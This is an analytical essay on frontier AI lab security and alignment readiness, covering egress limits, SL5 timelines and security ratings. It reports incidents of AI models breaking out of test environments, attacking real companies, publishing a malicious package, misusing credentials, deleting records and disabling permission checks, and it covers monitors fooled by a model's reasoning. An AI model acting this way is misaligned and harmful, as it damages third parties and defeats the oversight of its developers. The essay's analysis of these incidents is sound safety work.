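The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues do not derive these dates from a construction schedule, and the dates are close to the forecasts they cite, including OpenAI's plan for automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. The target is therefore based more on when labs may need SL5 than on how quickly anyone can build it.

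The Task Force wants a lab to do the slow work in advance, so that it can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives the goal as three to six months on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. This would let a lab delay the rules that most disrupt research. But someone would have to recognise up to six months ahead that the lab was about to build a model worth protecting at this level, which would be harder if research were speeding up.

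The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a special effort, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. The team is now working with frontier labs to build prototypes of SL5 data centres, according to *Guy*, MATS's profile of a team member. Those prototypes should give better evidence of how long SL5 takes to build than any estimate so far.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

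Model weights are an unusually large thing to steal, and both RAND and the Task Force take advantage of this. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy them out is

*time* = *size of the file* / *speed of the link*

Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could transfer the file in about 13 minutes, which could be before anyone reads the first alert.

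If the lab adopts a limit that RAND offered as an example for SL4, the data leaving in a year may not exceed 5% of the size of the weights. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits a second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem from the early 1990s. At that rate, the same theft would take 20 years even if nothing else used the link, and the model would be obsolete long before the thief finished.

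The limit has to be part of the hardware, for example a cable or device that cannot carry more data. A hacker who took over every computer in the enclave still could not raise it. It would work even if nobody noticed the attack and, unlike most protections, would still work well after the others had failed.

A thief could still cut the time to five years by storing each weight with a quarter as many bits, though the copy of the model would be somewhat worse. If the lab kept copies in ten enclaves and limited each one separately, a thief who had broken into all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and have all of it in two years. A lab should therefore set one limit for all copies combined and leave a wide margin.

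The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, which is why the building and staff rules matter. It also does little to protect algorithmic insights, some of which can leak through a glimpse of a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. It doesn't prevent sabotage either, because an attacker who wants to corrupt a model needs to get data in, not out.

Distillation is a less obvious gap. A token of plain text takes about four bytes, so 50 gigabytes could hold 12.5 billion tokens. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of using billions of tokens to train their own models, so a spy inside the outer zone who collected a year of the model's answers could have enough to be useful. The lab would have to guard those answers too, and Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the things to protect.

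By the same figures, the limit would allow about 400 tokens, or 300 words, a second. That would be enough for about 60 people reading continuously at five words a second, but far too little for a product with millions of users. It could also be too little for automated research. If each AI agent sent out 50 tokens a second, the limit would support only eight agents.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways around this. The lab could discard the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or send out only plans for experiments and have less capable models outside run them. Larger models would also help, since 5% of a ten-terabyte file is ten times as much data as 5% of a one-terabyte file. But the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need; otherwise, the lab will need other protections. The draft does not specify the actual limits.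 RAND's experts had already disagreed about the idea, with some calling it extremely useful and cheap, and others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

### What happened when Anthropic tried?

Anthropic has published the most useful record of a lab attempting some of this. In April 2026, it began two experimental security projects under its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was a mock research environment with extreme security. The other was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering.

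Within weeks, on 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted to use the same people and resources to strengthen its security more generally. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the main aims of the first phase. It had built a prototype of its key workflows and looked into which systems would take longest to change if it cut itself off from outside networks. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. Most of the effort went into running real workloads in the prototype to see how much productivity would fall. Anthropic chose not to focus on the corresponding physical security. It planned to start running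 models in isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no date for isolating its research.

This record supports the claim that isolation takes longer than a year, but less strongly than it first appears. Anthropic had a great deal of money and a clear motive, yet it spent about half a year on a prototype that left out most of the physical protection. Its doubts in May came from people who knew its systems well, and it did not withdraw them in its October update. But those doubts were formed before the testing, and Anthropic delayed the project because of other priorities, not a technical obstacle. A lab that put isolation first might move faster. The plan to isolate the machines that run models also suggests that some parts could be ready much sooner than others.

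For the general strengthening, Anthropic aims to make a "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list by 1 July 2027. These are meant to protect both its weights and its training from attack. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal, because it is building more of its own. The public version of the roadmap omits some details that could help attackers, so outsiders cannot tell how far up RAND's scale the full list would take the company.

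Anthropic forecasts that AI could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate top teams' research as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. If AI reaches that level early in the year and the security work finishes on its target date, the security will be in place several months after the capability it is meant to protect. Even then, Anthropic would not have the isolated research network that the SL5 draft calls for.

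### What would isolation cost?

Researchers in a frontier lab often write a few lines of code, run them on a model, look at the result and try again. The SL5 draft forbids this inside an enclave, where each new version of the code needs testing and a signature. If approval took a day, a researcher who now tries five versions in a day would need a working week to try them. RAND's SL4 measures include a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code used to access the weights, to give colleagues time to spot malicious ones.

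The rule that keeps each enclave in one building could hinder the largest training runs. Some labs may want to spread a run over several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could become impossible if the sites have to exchange data on encrypted drives. They mention daily deliveries of drives as one speculative solution. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to use instead.

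Aschenbrenner imagined a lab that accepted a 10% slowdown for security. Anthropic has tested how isolation affects productivity but has not published a figure, so nobody outside knows whether 10% is realistic. The size of the slowdown matters when leads are short. A lab that works at 90% of its old speed for a year loses about five weeks of progress. At 70%, it loses more than three and a half months, which is longer than the best closed models' three-month lead over China's best open-weight model. If all the leading American labs slowed down together, they wouldn't lose ground to each other, but they could still lose ground to China.

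Some people also worry that strict isolation would slow safety research, perhaps more than other work. Much of this research involves experimenting on the newest model, because no theory can yet predict well how it will behave. Researchers try to provoke it into deception, retrain it to see what changes, or examine the numbers inside it to understand how it reaches an answer. If security rules give only a few people access to the model, fewer people can look for its faults. Outside evaluators, who already have trouble getting access, could be shut out.

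The harm would depend on the kind of research. A team that questions a model and studies its answers could work from the outer zone, much as it does now. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, would be affected more because they need the weights and often produce a lot of data. Under the SL5 draft, they would have to work inside an enclave, using code the lab had approved in advance. They could develop their methods on less capable models outside the enclave, but the results might not carry over to the newest model.

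Isolation could also make a dangerous model safer to study. Thiergart and colleagues point out that many of the barriers that stop a spy from taking the weights would also stop a misaligned model from copying itself out. With these barriers, a lab could take its time over experiments that would be reckless on an internet-connected machine. This does not make up for the lost access, but it means that security can help safety research as well as hinder it.

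RAND's experts did not agree on an estimate of these costs either. They disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that threatened productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought better interfaces could ease the conflict by letting people use a model without being able to copy it.

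### Could AI shorten the work?

RAND made its five-year estimate before AI agents could do technical work that takes people days. Such agents could now help find flaws in a lab's software, rewrite unsafe code and watch its systems for intruders. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines, far too many for people to check by hand.

A result from Anthropic shows how much automation can speed up security testing. The company built an automated system to find ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outside experts competing for rewards. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, whereas the human contests had lasted weeks or months, and Anthropic reached this goal more than two months early. But the system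 was tested on filters for a model's answers, not on the defences around its weights. Those defences include guarded buildings, which an attacker can't test thousands of times from a desk, as they can a filter.

AI cannot speed up every part of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that the five years consist of two years of software and design work, followed by three years of construction, chip manufacturing and staff vetting. If AI made only the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to 3.2 years. Even if the first part took no time, the lab would still need three years. A lab that expects AI to help should therefore start with the buildings and chips, and can more safely leave some of the software until later.

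The physical work might also go faster than in this example. Engineers could use AI to design chips or plan a building, and a lab could convert an existing facility instead of building a new one. A lab can also pay for several approaches at once. But it would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips and for investigators to interview an employee's references.

Attackers will have the same tools. Nevo expects them to benefit sooner, because a defender has to test a new tool and get approval before using it on an important system. AI is also a new target. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in code to fool the AI that reviews it. They want labs to screen all incoming data for such tricks, but they call reliable detection an unsolved research problem, so labs can't predict when it will be available.

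### How good are the estimates?

The main estimates, from RAND, Nevo and the Task Force, agree that protection against the most capable states takes years. Nevo adds that if US national security depended on it tomorrow, the country would "still be years away". But the three estimates are not independent. Nevo led the RAND study, and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from that study. At least three security executives, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, advised both RAND and the Task Force. These people are well placed to judge, but they could agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

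Nobody has yet built an AI data centre that meets SL5, so the estimates can't be checked against a finished project. The need to design security into chips in advance is a solid reason to expect a delay of more than a year, and so is the need for special buildings. The total time is much less certain, because it depends on how many of the proposed measures a lab needs and whether they work together. Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether private vetting can be good enough, whether suitable chips will arrive in time, or whether a lab's own security chief can be trusted to certify its buildings.

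A lab that started at the end of 2026 and needed five years would finish at the end of 2031. If AI cut the work to 3.2 years, as in the example, the lab would finish in early 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, even the faster schedule would finish more than two years too late. If AGI comes in the mid-2030s, a lab could start two years from now and still finish in time on either schedule. A lab that began the one-year measures now would have most of them in place by the end of 2027, whether or not RAND's larger figure is right.

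## How well protected are the leading labs now?

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner reported that Google DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 on its own published scale of security levels from 0 to 4, meaning it had only the most basic measures. He read the scale as requiring about level 1.5 to stop well-resourced criminals or terrorists, level 3 to stop a state like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Google had invested in security for decades, so the low rating probably reflected a lack of special protection for AI models more than weak security in general.

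The newest ratings use RAND's scale, and Anthropic has a third scale, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The level numbers don't correspond across scales. The table shows roughly what each scale requires against three kinds of attacker.

| Scale | Criminal groups | Many intelligence agencies | The most capable states' top priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024, as Aschenbrenner read it | about 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
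| RAND | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | above ASL-3 | above ASL-3 |

### The December ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal. A lab at that level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers.

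Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind was perhaps the best protected lab in 2024. If he was right, OpenAI and Anthropic have since risen from 0 to about 1.5 on Google DeepMind's old scale, which is real progress in two and a half years. The comparison is rough because it combines Google DeepMind's description of itself with other people's judgment of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, gave a harsher assessment than the headline rating, telling the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said that to improve, they would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures slow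 research the most. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security did not match their own warnings about risk, and that the government should require more of them.

Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times described the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

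The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. An assessor without inside access may miss protections that the company keeps secret, or weaknesses that it hasn't found or disclosed, so the rating could be too low or too high. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic had published a higher estimate of its own.

### Which attackers does Anthropic expect to stop?

Anthropic's published account of its defences is close to the disputed rating. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, including security measures to keep model weights from non-state attackers. It described its current defences in an appendix to its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026. A security blogger's guide to that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies.

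The appendix puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that use a chain of new "zero-days", which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so has not fixed. This means that Anthropic does not claim its defences would prevent a theft by either, not that it would consider such a theft unimportant.

RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a lab's own staff as well as criminals. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, so it may be describing a lab slightly below SL3, as the Financial Times' sources did. This depends on what "sophisticated" means, because an engineer who copies files out of greed is much easier to stop than one trained by an intelligence agency.

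Suppose a hacker steals an Anthropic engineer's password. Under the ten controls in the appendix, he also needs the engineer's physical security key and a device that Anthropic has authorised. If he takes over an open session, he must log in again within the hour to keep using the most powerful cloud accounts, which reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations. The machines run only approved programs, which blocks most of his own tools, and barriers inside the network limit where he can go. He needs a second person's approval to reach the model weights. He cannot copy them to a storage account of his choice, a limit on outgoing data slows the transfer, and Anthropic centrally monitors for unusual activity throughout.

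A criminal group would struggle to get past all of these controls, but a leading state could look for unknown flaws in the software that enforces them, or recruit both an engineer and the colleague who approves that engineer's requests. Anthropic also redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls, and readers cannot tell which six. The secrecy is sensible, since the caveats might help an attacker, but it stops outsiders from judging whether the most important controls are among the weaker ones.

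Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. It expects attackers to improve faster than defenders as models become more capable. It is also closing off two other ways to get a Claude model without the safeguards, which are evading customer checks and distilling the model from its answers. As these become harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive, so a lab that fights distillation has more reason to guard its weights.

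The appendix also claims that no frontier developer can yet stop the attackers Anthropic leaves out of scope. This is believable, even though Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and has an interest in describing its own weakness as universal. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5, and the December ratings put OpenAI no higher than Anthropic. Google is the most likely exception because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, but the Financial Times' sources did not rate it.

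Anthropic has aimed to stop much the same attackers since May 2025, while its models have become much more capable. The ASL-3 standard first covered Claude Opus 4. By February 2026 it covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and by August it covered the Mythos models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3". According to Faisal, Anthropic concedes that its security is not good enough for models as capable as Opus 4 or beyond, which means it has been running models for more than a year that it thinks need better protection than it can give them.

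The August report disclosed "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic intends to use it only internally, so rivals cannot distil it and would have to steal it or build an equivalent. Mowshowitz puts its lead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index at only about a month of progress, though he suspects that this understates its value for research. A month's lead would hardly justify a major operation by a state, but theft will become more valuable if the next model Anthropic keeps to itself is further ahead.

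### The hardening drive of April 2026

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were running so many autonomous agents that the usual access controls no longer suited them, and new infrastructure was arriving too fast for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

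The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic says that fewer people and automated programs now have standing access to the systems that hold model weights or customer data. Standing access is always on, so a hacker who steals an account that has it can use it immediately. The company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it. Previously, an intruder could have used any route that nobody had thought to close. Anthropic also made its internal services check one another's identity, retired old configurations, tightened the isolation around its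 workloads and improved its monitoring of each machine.

These are sensible changes, but Anthropic does not disclose how many accounts lost access or whether hired attackers now find its systems harder to enter. If 150 engineers worked on the effort for two to three months, they put in about 25 to 38 person-years, some of which went to reliability and privacy.

The drive supports RAND's one-year estimate for the most urgent measures, but it is not evidence that SL4 is equally close. SL4 requires special hardware and redesigned data centres, which 150 product engineers could not produce in one spring.

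It also counts against a strong version of Aschenbrenner's claim that competition keeps labs from slowing down for security. Anthropic accepted a slowdown while competing closely with OpenAI and Google, though no law forced it to. But that slowdown was temporary. Anthropic has not yet agreed to isolate its research, which would slow the company for as long as the isolation lasted.

The drive left out test environments, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic discovered this gap in July, when it found that Claude models had reached real systems from a misconfigured test environment. It says its own security did not contribute, because the outside firm had left the internet connection open and the models didn't have to break out of anything.

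OpenAI had a more worrying incident that month. Its models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure and an outside company. RAND expects a lab at SL3 to withstand an attacker who knows of such a flaw, but here one layer of protection failed. The episode fits a rating of just below SL3, though it does not prove that an intruder could have reached the stored weights, because the models escaped from a test environment.

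In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI set out a plan to harden its research systems. The plan covers network and access controls across the research organisation, tighter confinement of running programs, regular automated security tests, and better monitoring and alerts. OpenAI also concluded that its controls must be independent of one another, which RAND had asked for in 2024.

Both companies have also started to recruit people who know how spies work. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, said that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Experienced recruits could help most with the insider problem, where the labs are weak and better software is of limited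 help, but they cannot give a lab a government's power to vet its staff.

### What have the labs promised?

Anthropic's published security goals exceed its current defences. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that the industry recommendations include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plans are less definite. It intends to complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and to keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of spying or sabotage.

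Anthropic thus recommends SL4 for everyone but has something close to SL3, and it promises to research how to go further. A critic could call this hypocritical. Anthropic could answer that it would lose ground to its rivals by adopting SL4 unless they had to pay for it too. Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning to call for rules that bind every lab.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the roadmap and the risk reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but pointed out that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It also worried that other labs would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An outside review of the weight security appendix would help reduce the reliance on self-reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report,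 but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

The other labs' promises are difficult to compare with Anthropic's because each company uses its own terms. In the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks:

- Google DeepMind recommended protection at roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.
- OpenAI linked its security controls to its own ratings of a model's abilities, "High" and "Critical".
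- xAI wrote that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, which is similar to the aim of ASL-3.
- Meta promised, for its most dangerous class of model, to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Google DeepMind's target would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because RAND has published a list of measures for SL4. Meta would be the hardest to hold to its promise, because it decides what is commercially practicable. Of the four statements, only xAI's describes security the company already had, and it offers an assurance instead of a measurement. These frameworks alone don't give enough information to place Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI on RAND's scale today, so it would be a mistake to assume that the three are better or worse protected than the two labs with ratings.

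### Contractors and an unwatched agent

Known lapses provide evidence beyond ratings and promises. In April 2026, the month the hardening drive began, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were misusing its models. A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used the key for unassigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks when they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with its biology blocking filters off.

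The contractors could send questions to Mythos Preview but could not copy it, and they did not reach model weights, customer data or Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic could end their access at any time, and did so within 90 minutes of learning about the problem. It closed the route the same day.

Anthropic responded quickly once it learned of the access, but it was slow to find out. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic learned of it only because someone outside the company spoke up. In that time, someone could do some damage without stealing any weights. Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful distillation attack, provided that they improve the copying model. Someone with a working key could collect that many in two weeks at a rate of 30 an hour. Neither account of the incident suggests that the contractors tried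 this, but a spy in the same position might have.

In another case from the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started helpers with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

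No thief was involved and the agent took nothing, but an intruder who took over the same employee's account could have run agents on the same cluster and avoided discovery by not breaking anything.

Anthropic's own monitoring did not raise the alarm in either case, which is a bad sign for defence against spies, who try not to be noticed. OpenAI did better in July, when it detected its models' unexpected behaviour itself, although a model attacking several systems at once is easier to spot than a patient human intruder.

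Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it chose to publish them, so they do not show that it is less secure than its rivals. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that Anthropic disclosed so many.

### Underprepared against whom?

Aschenbrenner's description of labs with only basic protection is out of date for at least OpenAI and Anthropic. A criminal group trying to steal their weights would now face several serious obstacles, and the publicly known lapses at most let outsiders use a model, not copy it. "Underprepared" is too strong a word for these labs' defences against criminals, although a lab that keeps adding data centres and thousands of agents can easily become less secure.

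Insiders are a greater weakness. The contractors needed only a flaw in a supplier's platform, and Linwei Ding took secrets from Google using just a notes application. The labs have improved since then. Two-person approval and the limits on outgoing data should make it much harder for one employee to leave with a model's weights. They give less protection against an employee who understands the defences and has a foreign agency's help, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise.

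The labs are clearly underprepared for attacks by states, even if no state makes AI its top priority. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 ordinary operations a year, and that SL4 is the lowest level that would probably stop most of them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached SL4. The evidence for this is better than for most claims about lab security, because the anonymous sources, Rosen and Anthropic's own report all agree, and Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to give a more favorable account.

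It is less clear that the labs are to blame for failing to stop a top-priority operation. If SL5 takes five years to build, a lab that started when Aschenbrenner published would expect to finish in the middle of 2029. The fairer criticism is that the labs have hardly started the slowest work. Anthropic spent the spring on measures that take months, and it has only a prototype of the isolated network, which would take years to build.

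Current model weights are only moderately valuable to a rival lab, but the labs also hold other secrets that an intelligence agency would want immediately. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal notes that an adversary who obtained these discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to decode them later.

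RAND's security levels measure how well a lab protects its model weights, so a lab at SL3 may be worse at protecting a discovery such as a way to break a cipher. Even the limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model by 20 years would let out a 100-kilobyte document explaining the method in about a minute. A mathematician could also remember it. For such secrets, labs depend mainly on the loyalty of the people who know them, and labs are already underprepared for a state that tries to recruit those people.

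## Are alignment work and the labs' own safety rules keeping pace?

Alignment is a research problem, so the case for starting early depends more on the order in which researchers must do the work than on how long construction takes.

### Can money buy back lost time?

Some research has to happen in sequence. Suppose a new way of training honest models needs six experiments, each lasting four months and each building on the result of the one before. One team would take two years. Sixty teams would also take two years, because nobody can design the second experiment until the first is over. If the rest of the project is 30 person-years of work that *n* researchers can share, the total time in years is

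*time* = 2 + 30/*n*

Ten researchers would need five years to finish the work, and a hundred would need 2.3 years. A lab that starts with one year left will not finish in time, however many people it hires.

Anthropic has struggled with reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to it, and Anthropic noticed only late in that model's training. The company then built tools to catch the behaviour and improved them with each generation of models, moving from a handful of automated checks to a review of every training environment (a set of practice tasks and the rules for scoring them). More money at the start would have paid for more checks, but it could not have revealed faults that appeared only in later models.

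People who doubt the value of starting early argue that the most useful alignment research studies the newest models, so nobody can do much of it years ahead. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were little more than chat programs. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left the safeguards for much later models largely undefined because they were hard to specify so far in advance. In 2026 its models misbehaved during hacking exercises that lasted 10 to 34 hours. A researcher in 2023 could have imagined such a failure but had no model that could work long enough to show it.

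Research can also go out of date before it is finished. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models would help people make biological weapons, but by the time the trial ended, the company had more powerful models. Both sides of the debate over urgent investment can use this example, because the results were out of date but more money would probably not have made the trial much faster.

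The two views fit different kinds of work. A lab can seal its test environments, keep logs and set up reviews before it knows how its next model will behave, but it can't study that model's faults until the model exists. If the most useful research can't start earlier, researchers have only the time between training a model and relying on it. Promises to slow down therefore matter more under the second view, because the lab must be willing to wait for that research.

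### Why does METR think the risk is low?

Anthropic's estimate of the danger has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

Anthropic's August report gives four reasons for rating the risk "low". The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The second is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm. The third is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The fourth is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm a misaligned model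 attempted.

Three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

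A lab cannot rely for long on its models' limited abilities to keep them safe, because it is working to make them more capable. If METR is right, the July models were safe mostly because of those limits. A sufficiently capable successor would not have them, and Anthropic's research is speeding up. Anthropic concedes in its report that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might already be better at acting covertly than it believes.

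Better alignment tests could replace this reassurance, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. METR (2026) raised this worry in March, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of the August report. Monitoring is not an easy substitute either, because it becomes harder as models advance.

The October review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could judge the argument but not investigate the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access in November, when it reviewed the section on automated research, and it again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

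### What happened when models reached real systems?

The best evidence of how models behave outside a proper test comes from misconfigured security exercises. Between January and July 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model hacks into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. One outside firm had built all the exercises. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September.

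The most worrying behavior came from Claude Mythos 5. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and needed an email address to register. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

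Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task.

A badly configured test cannot explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

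Other labs had similar failures, though in OpenAI's July breakout the models had to find a previously unknown flaw to escape. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report that models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems.

### Was it the test or the model?

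At first Anthropic mostly blamed the test. In its July report, it called the incidents closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to think the real targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and later walked the letter back, according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

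By September, Anthropic thought it had trusted what the models wrote in their reasoning too much. It reran Mythos 5 from different points in the incident, editing the evidence to show more clearly that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it hardly changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

In another test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the preceding story, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The other fault Anthropic names is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

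The faults differed between models. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but acted as if it had permission, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped unprompted, but it continued in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

None of the four models tried to hide what it had done, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that current models are scheming against their developers, though there is good evidence here that a model can do real damage just by persisting with a task. The exercises encouraged persistence, and Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users are much less likely to see behaviour like this.

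### What did Anthropic change?

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It then built a system that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When the system finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

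Outside testers now have to follow similar rules when they use unreleased models without the normal hacking safeguards. By default, they must block internet access and check that the block works before every test. They should first have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look outside it. Prompts must tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that there is no connection. This small change removes a false statement that may have helped the models explain away what they saw.

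Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new blocking system caught such behaviour reliably, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that it was in a simulation.

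### Could AI do the alignment research?

Many people at the labs hope to make up for the shortage of time by having AI do the research. If an AI could design and run each experiment in a tenth of the time, the two-year sequence in the earlier example would take about ten weeks.

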